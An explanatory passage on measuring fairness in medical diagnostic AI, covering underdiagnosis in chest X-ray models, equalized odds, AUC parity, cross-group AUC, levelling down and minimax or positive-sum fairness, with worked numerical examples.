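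Their main measure was the underdiagnosis rate, the share of patients with at least one disease whom the model labels "no finding". This is one minus the sensitivity for disease of any kind. They call it a false positive rate because they count "no finding" as the positive result. The overdiagnosis rate is the share of patients without disease whom the model flags as sick, or one minus the specificity. They used one threshold for all patients and averaged results over five training runs.

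In the Boston data, the only collection that recorded race and insurance, the models missed disease more often in women, patients under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. Miss rates were often higher still for patients in two of these groups. They were higher for Hispanic women than for white women, for example, and highest among under-20s who were also female, Black or on Medicaid.

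The Stanford data gave a similar picture for sex and age. In the National Institutes of Health data, however, the models missed disease most often in men and in people over 80. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest these results differ because the test set had only 37 "no finding" images from people over 80 and because the hospital admits only patients whose illness its researchers are studying.

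They also found that groups with more missed disease generally had fewer false alarms. If the models were just worse at reading some groups' X-rays, both kinds of error should be more common in those groups. The team concluded that the models were biased toward labeling these patients healthy.

Comparing accuracy can miss this pattern entirely, because changing the threshold raises one kind of error and lowers the other. Suppose half the patients in each of two groups are sick, and the invented test has a threshold of 0.5 in one group and 1.5 in the other. Its accuracy is 81.2% in both groups, but it misses 7% of the sick patients in the first and 31% in the second.

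### The dispute over the X-ray study

Two letters to *Nature Medicine*, which published the study, challenged it in 2022. In the more detailed one, *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) argued that the experiment could not show *algorithmic* underdiagnosis because the data could have caused the gaps in several ways.

One of these is prevalence. Depending on race, 7% to 9% of women over 40 in the Stanford data had "no finding", compared with 14% to 21% of women under 40. They argued that a single threshold should be expected to give different error rates for groups this different, even if the link between image and disease is the same for everyone.

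A network can often pick up a patient's age or sex from the image, learn that disease is rarer in some groups, and score those patients lower. Its sensitivity can then vary with prevalence, which doesn't happen when a test's score curves are fixed. Suppose a model turns the invented test's score into a probability of disease, using the prevalence in the patient's group, and calls a patient positive at 50% or more. That corresponds to a threshold of 1 on the original scale in a group where half the patients are sick, and 1.69 where a fifth are sick. The model then misses 16% of sick patients in the first group and 38% in the second, and gives false alarms to 16% and 4.5% of the healthy. This is the same pattern as in the X-ray study, even though the test separates sick from healthy patients equally well in both groups.

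The objection concerns the cause of the gap and does not make the gap less harmful. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had already written that a group is still at a disadvantage when a model misses more of its cases, even if the reason is that the disease is rarer in that group. Bernhardt and colleagues accept that patients may suffer equally whatever the cause, but reply that the remedy depends on the cause. Adjusting thresholds, or resampling or reweighting the training data, can correct a gap that comes from differences in prevalence, but if the labels are wrong, someone has to relabel the images.

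They also argue that mistakes in the labels can make an unfair model appear fair and a fair one appear unfair. Suppose doctors tend to miss disease in a certain group. Radiologists will then report "no finding" for some sick patients, and the labels will repeat the mistake. The 2021 team split each collection at random into training and test images, so the test labels would have the same mistakes. If doctors missed the disease in 20 of 100 sick patients from this group, a model that copied the doctors would match every label, while a model that found the disease in all 100 would be marked wrong on 20.

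Doctors' underdiagnosis is a problem for any audit that relies on routine hospital records, but it would not by itself produce this study's results. The fair model's 20 "errors" would count as false alarms, whereas the study found fewer false alarms in the underserved groups, along with more missed disease. Underdiagnosis could well make the true gap larger than the measured one.

Mistakes in the other direction could create it, because a model that correctly calls a healthy person healthy appears to miss disease if the label wrongly marks that person as sick. Such mistakes are quite possible, because software produced the labels by reading the radiologists' reports. Bernhardt and colleagues note that on a subset of the Stanford data, the software's "no finding" label had an F1 score of only 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement) against radiologists' own annotations. *Are Sex-based Physiological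 Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (2023) cites several other studies that found high error rates in such labels. The errors may also be uneven across groups. AuntMinnie's *NLPs show age bias when annotating chest x-rays* describes a test by Samantha Santomartino and colleagues of four labelling tools, which were 82.9% to 94.3% accurate overall but did poorly on reports about patients over 80.

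The other letter, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias* (Mukherjee, Shen and Liu, 2022), argued that researchers must rule out other differences between groups before they attribute a gap to race, sex or income. For example, the 2021 study left Medicare patients out of one analysis because Medicare mainly covers older people, so a gap between types of insurance could be due to age. The same worry applies to Medicaid if its patients were younger than average.

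According to the magazine The Pathologist, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues agreed in their reply with various points, particularly about prevalence, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of software to assign the "no finding" label. In 2021 they had already called for careful audits of automatic labels and warned that their own labels might contain doctors' biases.

So the evidence still supports the claim that one shared threshold gave these groups different error rates, as measured against the available labels, but there is much weaker support for the claim that the models themselves had learned to underdiagnose underserved patients. Newer models still have different error rates across groups at a shared threshold. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* tested a model trained on both images and text, and found that the rate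 of missed disease differed by about 20 points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40 in the Boston data. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, traced most gaps between racial groups within a hospital to the shared threshold.

### Sensitivity depends on how sick the patients are

Groups can differ in how advanced their disease is, as well as in prevalence. Most diseases are easier to detect once they are advanced, so a model's sensitivity for a group depends partly on when people in that group see a doctor. The dementia model identified 95.1% of the people who already had dementia at their visit, but only 80.8% of those who developed it within two years.

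Equalized odds can make an underserved group look favoured. If patients in one group see a doctor late, when the disease is further along, their scores on the invented test might centre on 2.5 instead of 2. At a threshold of 1, the test's sensitivity would be 93.3% for them and 84.1% for everyone else. Under equalized odds, the test would be unfair to the people who see a doctor early. Raising the late group's threshold to 1.5 would make the sensitivities equal, but the test would then miss nine more of every 100 sick people in a group that already gets care too late.

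The mix of diseases matters in a similar way when a model looks for any abnormality. In the X-ray study, patients whose disease the models missed were more likely than other sick patients to have a lung lesion and less likely to have pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). A model would therefore have a lower sensitivity for "any disease" in a group with more lesions and less fluid, even if its sensitivity for each condition were the same in every group.

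Comparing groups within the same stage or type of disease removes much of this distortion. But it also leaves fewer sick patients in each comparison, and small groups may have very few to begin with.

### Equal error rates and unequal predictive values

Under equalized odds, a test's positive predictive value will differ between groups if the disease is more common in one of them, unless the test gives no false alarms. Chouldechova proved a version of this result in 2017 while studying criminal risk scores, and Garg and colleagues derive the general result.

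The proof is short. In any group, the number of true positives is the number of patients times prevalence times sensitivity, and the number of false positives is the number of patients times (1 − prevalence) times the false positive rate. Dividing one by the other gives

true positives ÷ false positives = [prevalence ÷ (1 − prevalence)] × [sensitivity ÷ false positive rate]

Under equalized odds, the last bracket is the same in every group. If the prevalence differs, the first bracket differs, so the ratio of true to false positives differs, and the positive predictive value differs with it. The only way out is a false positive rate of zero, which makes every positive result correct. The same steps for negative results give

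true negatives ÷ false negatives = [(1 − prevalence) ÷ prevalence] × [specificity ÷ (1 − sensitivity)]

If a test satisfies equalized odds and prevalence differs between groups, its negative predictive value can be the same in each group only if its sensitivity is 100%. Both predictive values can be the same across groups only if the test never makes a mistake.

For the invented test at a threshold of 1, a positive result is right 84% of the time in a group where half the patients are sick, but only 57% of the time in a group where a fifth are. Moving the second group's threshold to 2 would raise that figure to about 85%, but the test would then find only half of the group's sick patients.

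Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues saw this conflict in their own data. Their models missed disease more often in women than in men and more often in younger patients than in older ones. But a "no finding" result was more likely to be correct for women and younger patients, which the researchers attributed to differences in prevalence. Someone who compared only how often "no finding" results were correct would have concluded that the models favoured the groups whose disease they missed most.

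Defenders of equal sensitivity and specificity can reasonably answer that a doctor who knows how common a disease is in a group can work out what a positive result means there. Nobody can follow up a missed case, because the result looks like an all-clear. This answer depends on doctors making that adjustment. If they treat everyone who tests positive, 43 of every 100 people they treat in the group with 20% prevalence will be healthy, compared with 16 in the group with 50%.

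### A separate threshold for each group

A single threshold rarely gives every group the same sensitivity and specificity, so equalized odds often requires a different threshold for each group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues want equal underdiagnosis rates but list many flaws in using separate thresholds. Small groups have too few patients to set a threshold reliably, and the number of thresholds grows exponentially with the number of attributes, such as race, sex, age and insurance. Race and ethnicity are partly social categories, and people may describe themselves differently at different times. The clinic also has to know each patient's group.

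Adjusting thresholds also can't always give two groups the same sensitivity and specificity. Changing a group's threshold only moves the group along its own ROC curve, so the two curves must cross or touch at the point the groups are meant to share. Often they don't, because the images are harder to read in one group. For example, breast tissue can leave the lungs underexposed in women's chest X-rays, as *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* explains.

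Suppose the invented test works less well in a second group, where sick patients' scores centre on 1.5 rather than 2. With a threshold of 0.75, its sensitivity and specificity there are both 77.3%, compared with 84.1% in the first group at a threshold of 1. No threshold gives the second group 84.1% on both. One way to achieve equalized odds is to ignore the test for a random fifth of the first group's patients and toss a coin for them, which lowers that group's sensitivity and specificity to 77.3%. This levelling down helps no one in the second group. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues doubt that it is ethically desirable, and Ricci Lara and colleagues warn that deliberately worsening one group's predictions also raises legal problems.

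Equal sensitivity alone is much easier to achieve. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.5 raises its sensitivity to 84.1%, the same as the first group's, without changing the first group's results. But 30.9% of healthy people in the second group now get a false alarm, compared with 15.9% in the first. For a disease like glaucoma, many people would accept that trade-off. The test is still worse for the second group at any threshold.

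## The case for giving every group the same AUC

In the last example, the invented test worked less well for a group whose sick patients' scores centre on 1.5 instead of 2, and no threshold could make up the difference. People who favour equal AUC look for this kind of unfairness, because a clinic can change its threshold but not how well the scores separate sick from healthy patients. The AUC is 0.856 in that group and 0.921 in the other, whichever threshold the clinic picks.

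Write S₁ for the score of a random sick patient and S₀ for the score of a random healthy one. AUC parity then requires

P(S₁ > S₀ | both in group a) = P(S₁ > S₀ | both in group a′)

*Quantifying fairness and discrimination in predictive models* (2022), a survey of fairness measures, calls equal AUC across groups "AUC fairness" and credits Borkan and colleagues with the definition.

The usual argument for equal AUC is that AUC doesn't depend on disease rates. If a test works identically in two groups with different rates, its accuracy can differ between them, but its AUC is the same. Fong, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness for AUC via Feature Augmentation*, add that AUC can be used without agreeing on a threshold, which helps when several people will use a score and each would choose a different one. A single radiologist might also set a higher threshold for treatment than for a follow-up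 scan.

Fong and colleagues also conclude that if a model's inputs carry little information about one group, reworking the algorithm will not help that group, so the developer should collect a new measurement. They recommend the one that most raises the lower AUC. They warn against choosing the one that most narrows the gap between the groups' AUCs, because that rule can pick a measurement that is useless for everybody.

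The AUC is independent of prevalence only as long as the score distributions of the sick and the healthy stay the same. If patients in one group see a doctor late and their scores centre on 2.5, as in the earlier example, the test's AUC for them is 0.961. A group that gets care too late would then look favoured under equal AUC, as it does under equal sensitivity.

### The AUC gap and the worst-group AUC

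Researchers in medical imaging usually report the AUC gap (the highest group AUC minus the lowest) and the worst-group AUC (the lowest group AUC). *MEDFAIR* (2022), a benchmark of fairness methods for medical images, uses both.

The AUC gap between groups and the worst-group AUC can favor different models. *FairTune* (Dutt, Bohdal and colleagues, 2023) adapted a general image-recognition network to seven medical datasets by searching for which parts to retrain, and kept the version with the highest worst-group AUC on patients outside the training set. On a set of eye images for glaucoma, retraining the whole network gave a gap of 0.002 between men and women and a worst-group AUC of 0.888. The *FairTune* version had a larger gap, 0.036, but a worst-group AUC of 0.902, so choosing the model with the smaller gap would have meant a lower AUC for both men and women.

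On the same images, a network trained from scratch had the smallest gap between age groups, 0.025, but its overall AUC was 0.475, slightly worse than chance.

Franco, Mahlow and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Quantum Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, made the AUC gap their main fairness measure because it needs no fixed threshold and disease rates may differ between groups. They compared ordinary classifiers with simulated quantum ones and included large pre-trained models as a reference. One of these, PanDerm, classified skin lesions as malignant or benign. Its AUC was 0.858 for the lightest skin types (I and II on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale), 0.759 for types III and IV, and 0.811 for the darkest, so the gap between the best and worst groups was 0.099. PanDerm did worst on the middle group, which a comparison of "light" with "dark" skin could have missed.

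An overall AUC can hide much worse performance in one group. One standard classifier, trained to find fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, had an AUC of 0.783 over all patients but 0.531 for those aged 40 and under.

To guard against levelling down, Franco and colleagues accepted a fairness method only if it narrowed the gap and lowered overall AUC by no more than 0.02. The model with the smallest gap in their skin experiment, 0.011, failed this test because its overall AUC had dropped from 0.737 to 0.695. Another model passed, cutting its gap from 0.229 to 0.083 while its overall AUC rose from 0.793 to 0.808. Because the rule limits only the drop in overall AUC, one group's AUC could still fall further. The test sets were also small and the group figures have no confidence intervals, so they are better evidence that gaps exist than of how large they are.

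### Equal AUCs with unequal error rates

Suppose the invented test adds 0.5 to the score of every patient in group B, sick or healthy, perhaps because a different scanner makes all of their images look slightly more abnormal. Nobody's rank within the group changes, so the AUC doesn't either. With a shared threshold of 1, the results are:

| Group | Healthy scores centre on | Sick scores centre on | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
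|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 2 | 0.921 | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| B | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.921 | 93.3% | 69.1% |

Nearly a third of healthy people in group B get a false alarm, about twice the share in group A, while the test misses more than twice as many of group A's sick patients as of group B's. An audit that compared AUCs would not detect these differences. Real models shift scores like this too. Lotfinia and colleagues found that most racial gaps within a hospital came from the shared threshold, which suggests that such shifts are common.

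This example contradicts a published defence of the AUC. In *Deep learning-based prediction of one-year mortality in Finland*, Vabalas, Hartonen and colleagues (2024) used national registers to predict who would die within a year, and compared their model's AUC across social groups. They reasoned that the AUC is calculated from sensitivity and the false positive rate, so it "could be seen as" equalized odds at all thresholds.

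Equal AUCs don't guarantee equalized odds, which requires both groups to have the same sensitivity and specificity at a shared threshold. A test can have the same AUC in groups A and B but higher sensitivity and lower specificity in group B at every shared threshold. If sensitivity and specificity do match at every threshold, the two groups have the same ROC curve and therefore the same AUC.

The claim could still hold if each group had its own threshold. In the example it does, since a threshold of 1.5 in group B gives exactly group A's results. But this works because the two ROC curves are identical, and equal AUCs do not guarantee identical curves.

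Take a third group, C, whose healthy patients' scores centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, as in group A. Its sick patients vary more, perhaps because some have very early disease and others very advanced disease, and their scores centre on 3.16 with a standard deviation of 2. For two bell curves, the AUC depends on the distance between the centres divided by the square root of the sum of the two squared standard deviations. That is 2 ÷ √2 in group A and 3.16 ÷ √5 in group C, both about 1.41, so the AUC is 0.921 in each. Their sensitivities at matching false positive rates are:

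| False positive rate | Sensitivity, group A | Sensitivity, group C |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 48% | 71% |
| 10% | 76% | 83% |
| 20% | 88% | 88% |
| 40% | 96% | 93% |

The two ROC curves cross at a false positive rate of about 20%. Below that rate, the test detects a larger share of cases in group C, and above it, a larger share in group A. These differences cancel exactly in the AUC, which is the average sensitivity over all false positive rates, so the two groups have the same AUC.

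The average also gives equal weight to false positive rates that no clinic would accept. A screening programme that can accept false positives in only 2% of healthy people would find 71% of the disease in group C and 48% in group A, so it would not serve the two groups equally. When the acceptable false positive rate is known even roughly, it is better to compare sensitivity at that rate, alongside the AUC.

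In the Finnish study, the model's AUC among people over 65 rose from 0.824 for those with the lowest pensions to 0.874 for those with the highest. Vabalas and colleagues also measured sensitivity and specificity separately, which showed that most of the rise came from specificity, meaning the model was better at recognizing which of the richer pensioners would survive the year.

Other researchers distinguish between AUC differences and equalized odds. *KAISEN* (2026), a tool for auditing clinical risk models, calculates them separately without claiming to satisfy both. In *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification* (2026), a training method aimed at error rates produced the smallest equalized-odds disparities of all the methods compared on two datasets. Overall AUC fell by only 0.006 on one and 0.007 on the other, so error rates can change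 considerably with little change in AUC.

### Ranking patients from different groups

A group's AUC is based only on comparisons between sick and healthy patients in that group. But hospitals often put patients from every group in one queue, for example when software sets the order in which a radiologist reads scans. That order also depends on comparisons between patients in different groups.

Suppose 1,000 patients from group A and 1,000 from group B join such a queue, and 200 in each group are sick. Half of group A's sick patients, 100 people, score below 2. They wait behind 53 healthy patients from group B who score above 2, some because of the extra half point and others because their own readings are high. Group B's sick patients fare better. Only 62 of them score below 2, and they wait behind only 18 healthy patients from group A who score above 2.

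Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, proposed a measure for this, the cross-group AUC or xAUC:

xAUC(a, b) = P(a random sick patient from group a scores higher than a random healthy patient from group b)

xAUC has two values for each pair of groups. In the invented test, sick patients in group A centre on 2 and healthy ones in group B on 0.5, a distance of 1.5, so xAUC(A, B) is 0.856. In the other direction the distance is 2.5, so xAUC(B, A) is 0.961. A sick patient from group A is therefore much more likely to score below a healthy patient from group B than a sick patient from group B is to score below a healthy one from group A. Pooling all patients hides this difference almost completely. With equal numbers in each group, the overall AUC is the average of the two within-group and two cross-group figures, which is 0.915, barely below the within-group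 AUC of 0.921.

Kallus and Zhou found the same pattern in data from the Framingham Heart Study. Their model predicted who would develop coronary heart disease within ten years, with an AUC of 0.768 for both men and women. But a man who developed the disease ranked above a woman who did not in 79.5% of pairs, while a woman who developed it ranked above a man who did not in only 73.7%. If preventive care went first to the people with the highest scores, women who needed it would wait behind men who didn't more often than the reverse.

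The gap was far larger in the criminal risk data behind the "accuracy equity" dispute. Kallus and Zhou trained their own model on those data, and its AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.737) than for white ones (0.701). But in 60.4% of comparisons between a Black defendant who did not reoffend and a white defendant who reoffended violently, it ranked the Black defendant as safer. When the races were swapped, it ranked the white defendant as safer 81.3% of the time.

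A difference between the two cross-group AUCs isn't necessarily unfair, because a score that gives accurate probabilities of disease can produce one. The model described earlier, which turns the invented test's score into a probability of disease, is an example. If half of one group is sick but only a fifth of the other, the model in effect lowers the second group's scores by 0.69, so the cross-group AUCs are 0.972 and 0.822, although the AUC within each group is still 0.921. In the Framingham data, too, some of the gap may reflect a higher rate of heart disease in men. Kallus and Zhou acknowledge that when disease rates differ, treating the gap as a wrong assumes that a random healthy person from either group should face a similar risk of misranking.

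They also tried removing the gap by reshaping one group's scores. In the heart data, this brought the two cross-group figures to 0.761 and 0.758 without lowering the overall AUC. The correction preserves the order of scores within each group, but, like separate thresholds, it requires the clinic to know which group each patient belongs to. If the original scores were accurate probabilities, the correction also makes them less accurate.

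A simpler variant compares each group's healthy patients with sick patients from all groups together. *(Predictable) performance bias in unsupervised anomaly detection* (Meissen, Breuer and colleagues, 2024) calls it the subgroup-AUROC, though Kallus and Zhou had already defined the same quantity. Meissen and colleagues trained models on healthy chest X-rays alone, so that anything unusual would get a high score. When a group was scarce in the training data, the models scored its healthy members as unusual too, which caused more false alarms. Ordinary group AUCs did not show this, but the subgroup-AUROC fell along with the group's share of the training images. In the invented test it is 0.941 for group A and 0.888 for group B, which correctly shows that healthy people in group B are at greater risk of a false alarm.

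The choice of comparison can reverse the result. When Vabalas and colleagues compared people who would die with survivors of all ages, the Finnish mortality model was better at picking out older people than younger ones. When they used survivors of about the same age, it was worse. A basic model that used only age and sex had an overall AUC of 0.897 but was close to chance within nearly every age band. Both results are correct. Comparison with everyone is right for finding the people in a country most likely to die, while comparison within an age band is right for deciding which of several 85-year-olds is frailest.

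### Group-level measures and the PREVENT equations

Comparing ten groups produces 100 AUCs, 10 within groups and 90 between groups. *A Simplified Metric to Streamline Between-Group Fairness Assessment for Predictive Models* (Wang, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes the group-level AUC to reduce these to one figure per group. It is the share of pairs that the model ranks correctly, among all pairs of one sick and one healthy person in which at least one belongs to the group.

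They proposed a matching version of the concordance index, a measure similar to the AUC for studies that follow people over time. The index is the chance that, of two people, the one who falls ill sooner had the higher predicted risk.

Wang and colleagues tried both on PREVENT, a set of equations that estimate a person's ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease caused by clogged arteries. They tested on US health records from 166,088 people, 2,934 of whom developed the disease.

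| Group | AUC within group | Group-level AUC | Concordance within group | Group-level concordance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 0.785 | 0.710 | 0.769 | 0.840 |
| Black | 0.772 | 0.790 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| White | 0.773 | 0.789 | 0.776 | 0.767 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 0.781 | 0.710 | 0.779 | 0.841 |
| Not Hispanic or Latino | 0.777 | 0.785 | 0.789 | 0.775 |
| Public insurance | 0.676 | 0.825 | 0.683 | 0.630 |

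The equations seem to work about equally well within each racial and ethnic group. The group-level figures differ much more, and Wang and colleagues take this as evidence of disparities that the usual comparison misses.

The two group-level measures give conflicting results. The equations perform worst for Asian and Hispanic patients by group-level AUC, but best for them by group-level concordance. For people with public insurance, the AUC rises from 0.676 to 0.825 once the comparison includes other groups, while concordance falls from 0.683 to 0.630. All six rows of the table show a similar reversal.

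The two measures should be close because fewer than 2% of the people developed the disease, so nearly every pair in either calculation consists of one person who did and one who didn't. Within each group, they agree to within 0.02. One possible cause of the reversal is that the concordance index leaves out pairs in which one person's record ends before the other falls ill, which could matter if some groups have shorter records. Wang and colleagues do not discuss the reversal, and until someone explains it, neither column is a sound basis for saying which patients PREVENT performs poorly for.

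A second weakness of the group-level AUC is that it can hide unequal cross-group AUCs, as the invented test shows. With only groups A and B, both groups' figures include the same cross-group pairs. If the groups are the same size and have the same disease rate, the group-level AUC is 0.913 for each, even though one cross-group AUC is 0.856 and the other 0.961. Wang and colleagues mention that their measure does not distinguish whether the group's member is the sick or the healthy one in a pair, and count this as a gain in simplicity. But without that distinction, the measure cannot show which group's sick patients more often wait behind healthy patients from the other group.

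The measure also weights each kind of pair by how many there are, so it can change with a group's size and disease rate and loses the AUC's main advantage. It is best used for a first look across many groups, followed by a check of the cross-group figures wherever it shows a large difference.

### Matching the measure to the decision

The plain within-group AUC suits a model still in development, when nobody has chosen a threshold and developers want to know whether the model has learned as much about one group as another. It also suits a test that doctors use only within one group, or with a separate threshold for each group. In these cases the worst-group AUC is a safer target than equal AUC, because making the model worse for the best-served group cannot raise it.

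When patients from all groups compete for the same appointments or places in a queue, the cross-group AUC describes their situation better than each group's own AUC does. Once a clinic has chosen a threshold, the error rates its patients face depend on the sensitivity and specificity at that threshold, whatever the AUC.

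## The case for the best achievable accuracy in each group

Equal accuracy, equalized odds and AUC parity each require some performance measure to be the same in every group. Some researchers think equality is the wrong target for diagnosis, because a sick patient needs the best diagnosis available and gains nothing if diagnoses in another group get worse. They think each group should get the most accurate test that the data allow, even if accuracy then differs between groups.

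Mert Sabuncu, Alan Wang and Minh Nguyen made this case in the journal *NEJM AI* in January 2025, in an article whose title calls for "a focus on accuracy, not fairness". According to a reply by Tan and Benos (2025), *Addressing Intersectionality, Explainability, and Ethics in AI-Driven Diagnostics*, the three argue that developers should optimize performance within each sub-population before they try to achieve equity between sub-populations. They also argue that developers should use attributes such as race and gender if that makes diagnoses more accurate, and that dividing patients more finely might help small groups.

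The position is less harsh than the title makes it sound, because it requires the best achievable accuracy for every group, even one that makes up 2% of patients. A developer who cared only about overall accuracy could ignore a group that small.

The argument works best where patients don't compete with each other, since one patient's correct diagnosis takes nothing from anyone else. In the *MEDFAIR* benchmark, Zong, Yang and Hospedales distinguish diagnosis from decisions such as who gets an intensive care bed. They recommend looking at equality between groups for those decisions, because a bed given to one patient is unavailable to another.

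### The reply from Tan and Benos

In their reply, Tan and Benos object mainly to how the groups are defined. They say Sabuncu and colleagues mention racial sub-populations but never explain how to define them. Race has no consistent genetic basis, and a label such as "Asian" or "Black" covers very different people. Disadvantages also overlap, so a test tuned for women and separately for Black patients may still fail a Black woman with a low income.

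Finer groups would address some of this, but they soon contain too few patients. Two sexes, five racial categories, four age bands and two kinds of insurance make 80 groups. A study of 10,000 patients would have 125 in each on average, and only 12 or 13 of them would be sick at a prevalence of 10%. Tan and Benos add that collecting sensitive attributes makes it easier to identify patients in supposedly anonymous data.

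These are real problems, but most of them apply equally to the criteria that Sabuncu and colleagues reject. Comparing accuracy between groups, for example, also requires deciding what the groups are. The privacy objection does apply more strongly to their proposal, because a model that uses race requires the patient's race at every diagnosis, while an audit requires it only for the test data. Tan and Benos want to balance accuracy with fairness, privacy and inclusivity, but do not say how much accuracy they would give up, or for whom.

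Masroor, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fairness Beyond Demographics* that optimizing for sex or age alone overlooks hidden groupings in the images, which may show more about where a model makes errors.

### Levelling down

*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) describes two ways a developer can make a performance figure equal across groups. The developer can change the model for the disadvantaged group, for example by raising its sensitivity with some loss of accuracy. The other way is levelling down, which harms the advantaged group and only narrows the gap.

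The coin tosses that gave the invented test equalized odds were deliberate levelling down. More often, levelling down happens unintentionally during training, as in the glaucoma study, where the gap closed because the model got fewer Hispanic patients right. *MEDFAIR* cites Zietlow and colleagues, who found that large image-recognition networks usually reach parity by getting worse for the better-served group, and that in practice they often get worse for both groups. In *Achieving Fairness Without Harm via Selective Demographic Experts* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an ordinary network for skin images had a 13% gap in AUC between younger and older patients. Standard fairness constraints narrowed the gap but lowered the AUC of both groups.

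The problem also arises outside imaging. In *A comparison of approaches to improve worst-case predictive model performance*, Pfohl, Zhang and colleagues (2022) studied models that predict outcomes from health records. They describe it as a known concern that fairness constraints often fail to improve the model for any group and can make it fit worse for all of them.

### Minimax and positive-sum fairness

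Two alternatives to parity are meant to rule this out. Suppose a hospital uses the invented test on the two groups from the coin-toss example, where sick patients' scores centre on 2 in the first group and 1.5 in the second. Each group has its own threshold, halfway between the centres of its healthy and sick patients' scores, so sensitivity, specificity and accuracy are equal within each group. The hospital could add the coin tosses or buy one of two new models. With Model X, sick patients' scores centre on 1.7 in both groups. With Model Y, they centre on 2.4 in the first group and 1.6 in the second.

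| Option | Accuracy, first group | Accuracy, second group | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current test | 84.1% | 77.3% | 6.8 |
| Current test with coin tosses | 77.3% | 77.3% | 0 |
| Model X | 80.2% | 80.2% | 0 |
| Model Y | 88.5% | 78.8% | 9.7 |

By the accuracy gap, the coin tosses are as good as Model X, although Model X is better for everyone.

Minimax fairness, also called max-min fairness, looks only at the worst result. Write U for a model's performance in a group. The fairest model is then the one with the highest value of

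min over groups a of U(a)

The *MEDFAIR* team traces the minimax principle to the philosopher John Rawls and considers it a better fit for diagnosis than parity. Model X is the best choice under minimax, because its lowest group accuracy, 80.2%, is the highest of any model's. But minimax alone gives no reason to avoid levelling down, since the current test and the coin-toss version have the same lowest accuracy, 77.3%. The *MEDFAIR* team therefore first discards any model that another model beats in one group without losing in any other. This removes the coin-toss version, and also the current test, because Model Y beats it in both groups.

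Belhadj, Park and colleagues (2024) propose a different rule in *Positive-Sum Fairness*. They accept a wider gap if performance improves overall and no group pays for it. In its strict form, the rule requires

min over groups a of [U(a) for the new model − U(a) for the old model] ≥ 0

Model Y passes, since the groups gain 4.4 and 1.5 points. Model X fails because the first group loses 3.9 points.

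Belhadj and colleagues tried the idea on chest X-rays from the Boston hospital collection, with 237,972 images for training and 3,403 for testing. They compared an ordinary network with three variants. One took the patient's race as an input, one was trained to predict race as well as disease, and one was trained to remove racial information from its internal representation of the image. For lung lesions, adding race as an input raised the AUC of every racial group but widened the gap between them. Removing racial information narrowed the gap but lowered the AUC of at least one group.

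The measured changes are less certain than the idea behind them. Belhadj and colleagues included any group with at least five positive and five negative cases, but an AUC based on five sick patients varies a lot by chance. A new model can also easily fail the strict rule by chance. If it were exactly as good as the old one for all five racial groups, and each group's measured result were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, there would be only a 1 in 32 chance that none fell.

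Positive-sum fairness also uses the old model as its baseline. A change that raised the worst-served group by ten points and lowered the best-served group by a tenth of a point would fail the strict rule, regardless of how the best-served group got its lead. Belhadj and colleagues allow a softer trade-off and advise using their measure alongside others.

### What MEDFAIR found about bias reduction

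In 2022 *MEDFAIR* tested ten methods for reducing bias against ordinary training, using more than 7,000 networks and ten public datasets that included X-rays, skin photographs and brain scans. Some methods showed the network patients from small groups more often. Others tried to hide the patient's group from the network or concentrated on the group with the largest error.

They ranked the methods on every combination of dataset and patient attribute, then tested whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would explain. No method was significantly better than ordinary training on worst-group AUC, the AUC gap or overall AUC. This also held when they tested the networks on images from a different source, where some methods that had ranked above ordinary training ranked below it.

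SWAD, the highest-ranked method for both worst-group and overall AUC, does not use information about demographic groups. It averages many versions of a network saved during training, which makes the result more robust. The team noticed that methods of this kind could improve performance for every group and still widen the gap between groups. They asked whether that should count as fairer, and under the positive-sum rule it does.

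Changing how the final network is chosen took much less work and did help. Training produces many candidate versions of a network, and developers usually keep the one with the highest overall AUC. Discarding versions that another version beat in the way described above, then keeping the one with the highest worst-group AUC, significantly raised worst-group AUC without significantly lowering overall AUC.

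A non-significant result does not rule out a benefit, since a rank test over ten datasets can miss a modest one. The networks were also small ResNet-18 models. *FairMedFM* (2024), a later benchmark, covers 20 foundation models (large models pre-trained on broad data) across 17 datasets, and describes work on bias in such models as still at an early stage.

### Why a model does worse for one group

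Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, find the weak record of these methods unsurprising. A model can do worse for a group because it falls short of the best achievable accuracy there, or because the diagnosis is harder in that group even for the best possible model. Training methods can only address the first cause.

They separate the two with a standard formula from statistics. For any group, a model's average squared error is

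squared bias + variance + irreducible error

Bias is how far the model's average prediction, over many possible training sets, lies from the best possible prediction. Variance is how much its predictions change from one training set to the next. Irreducible error is the error that remains even with the best possible prediction, because the inputs don't fully determine whether the patient is sick.

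Bias and variance tend to be larger for small groups. Ordinary training minimizes average error, so the majority counts most. If a network is too simple to fit both groups, it will fit the majority, which adds bias for the minority. If it is very flexible but is trained on few patients from the minority, its predictions for them will be erratic, which adds variance. Data from more patients can reduce both terms, but not the irreducible error.

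Petersen and colleagues illustrate this with a 2020 study of chest X-rays by Larrazabal and colleagues. Networks trained on equal numbers of men and women did worse on women for some conditions, such as pneumothorax (a collapsed lung). Training on women alone narrowed the gap but did not close it. The networks trained on both sexes therefore seem to have fallen short of the best achievable accuracy for women, but the remaining gap suggests that women's images are harder to read, perhaps because of the breast tissue in front of the lungs. No condition showed a clear reverse pattern.

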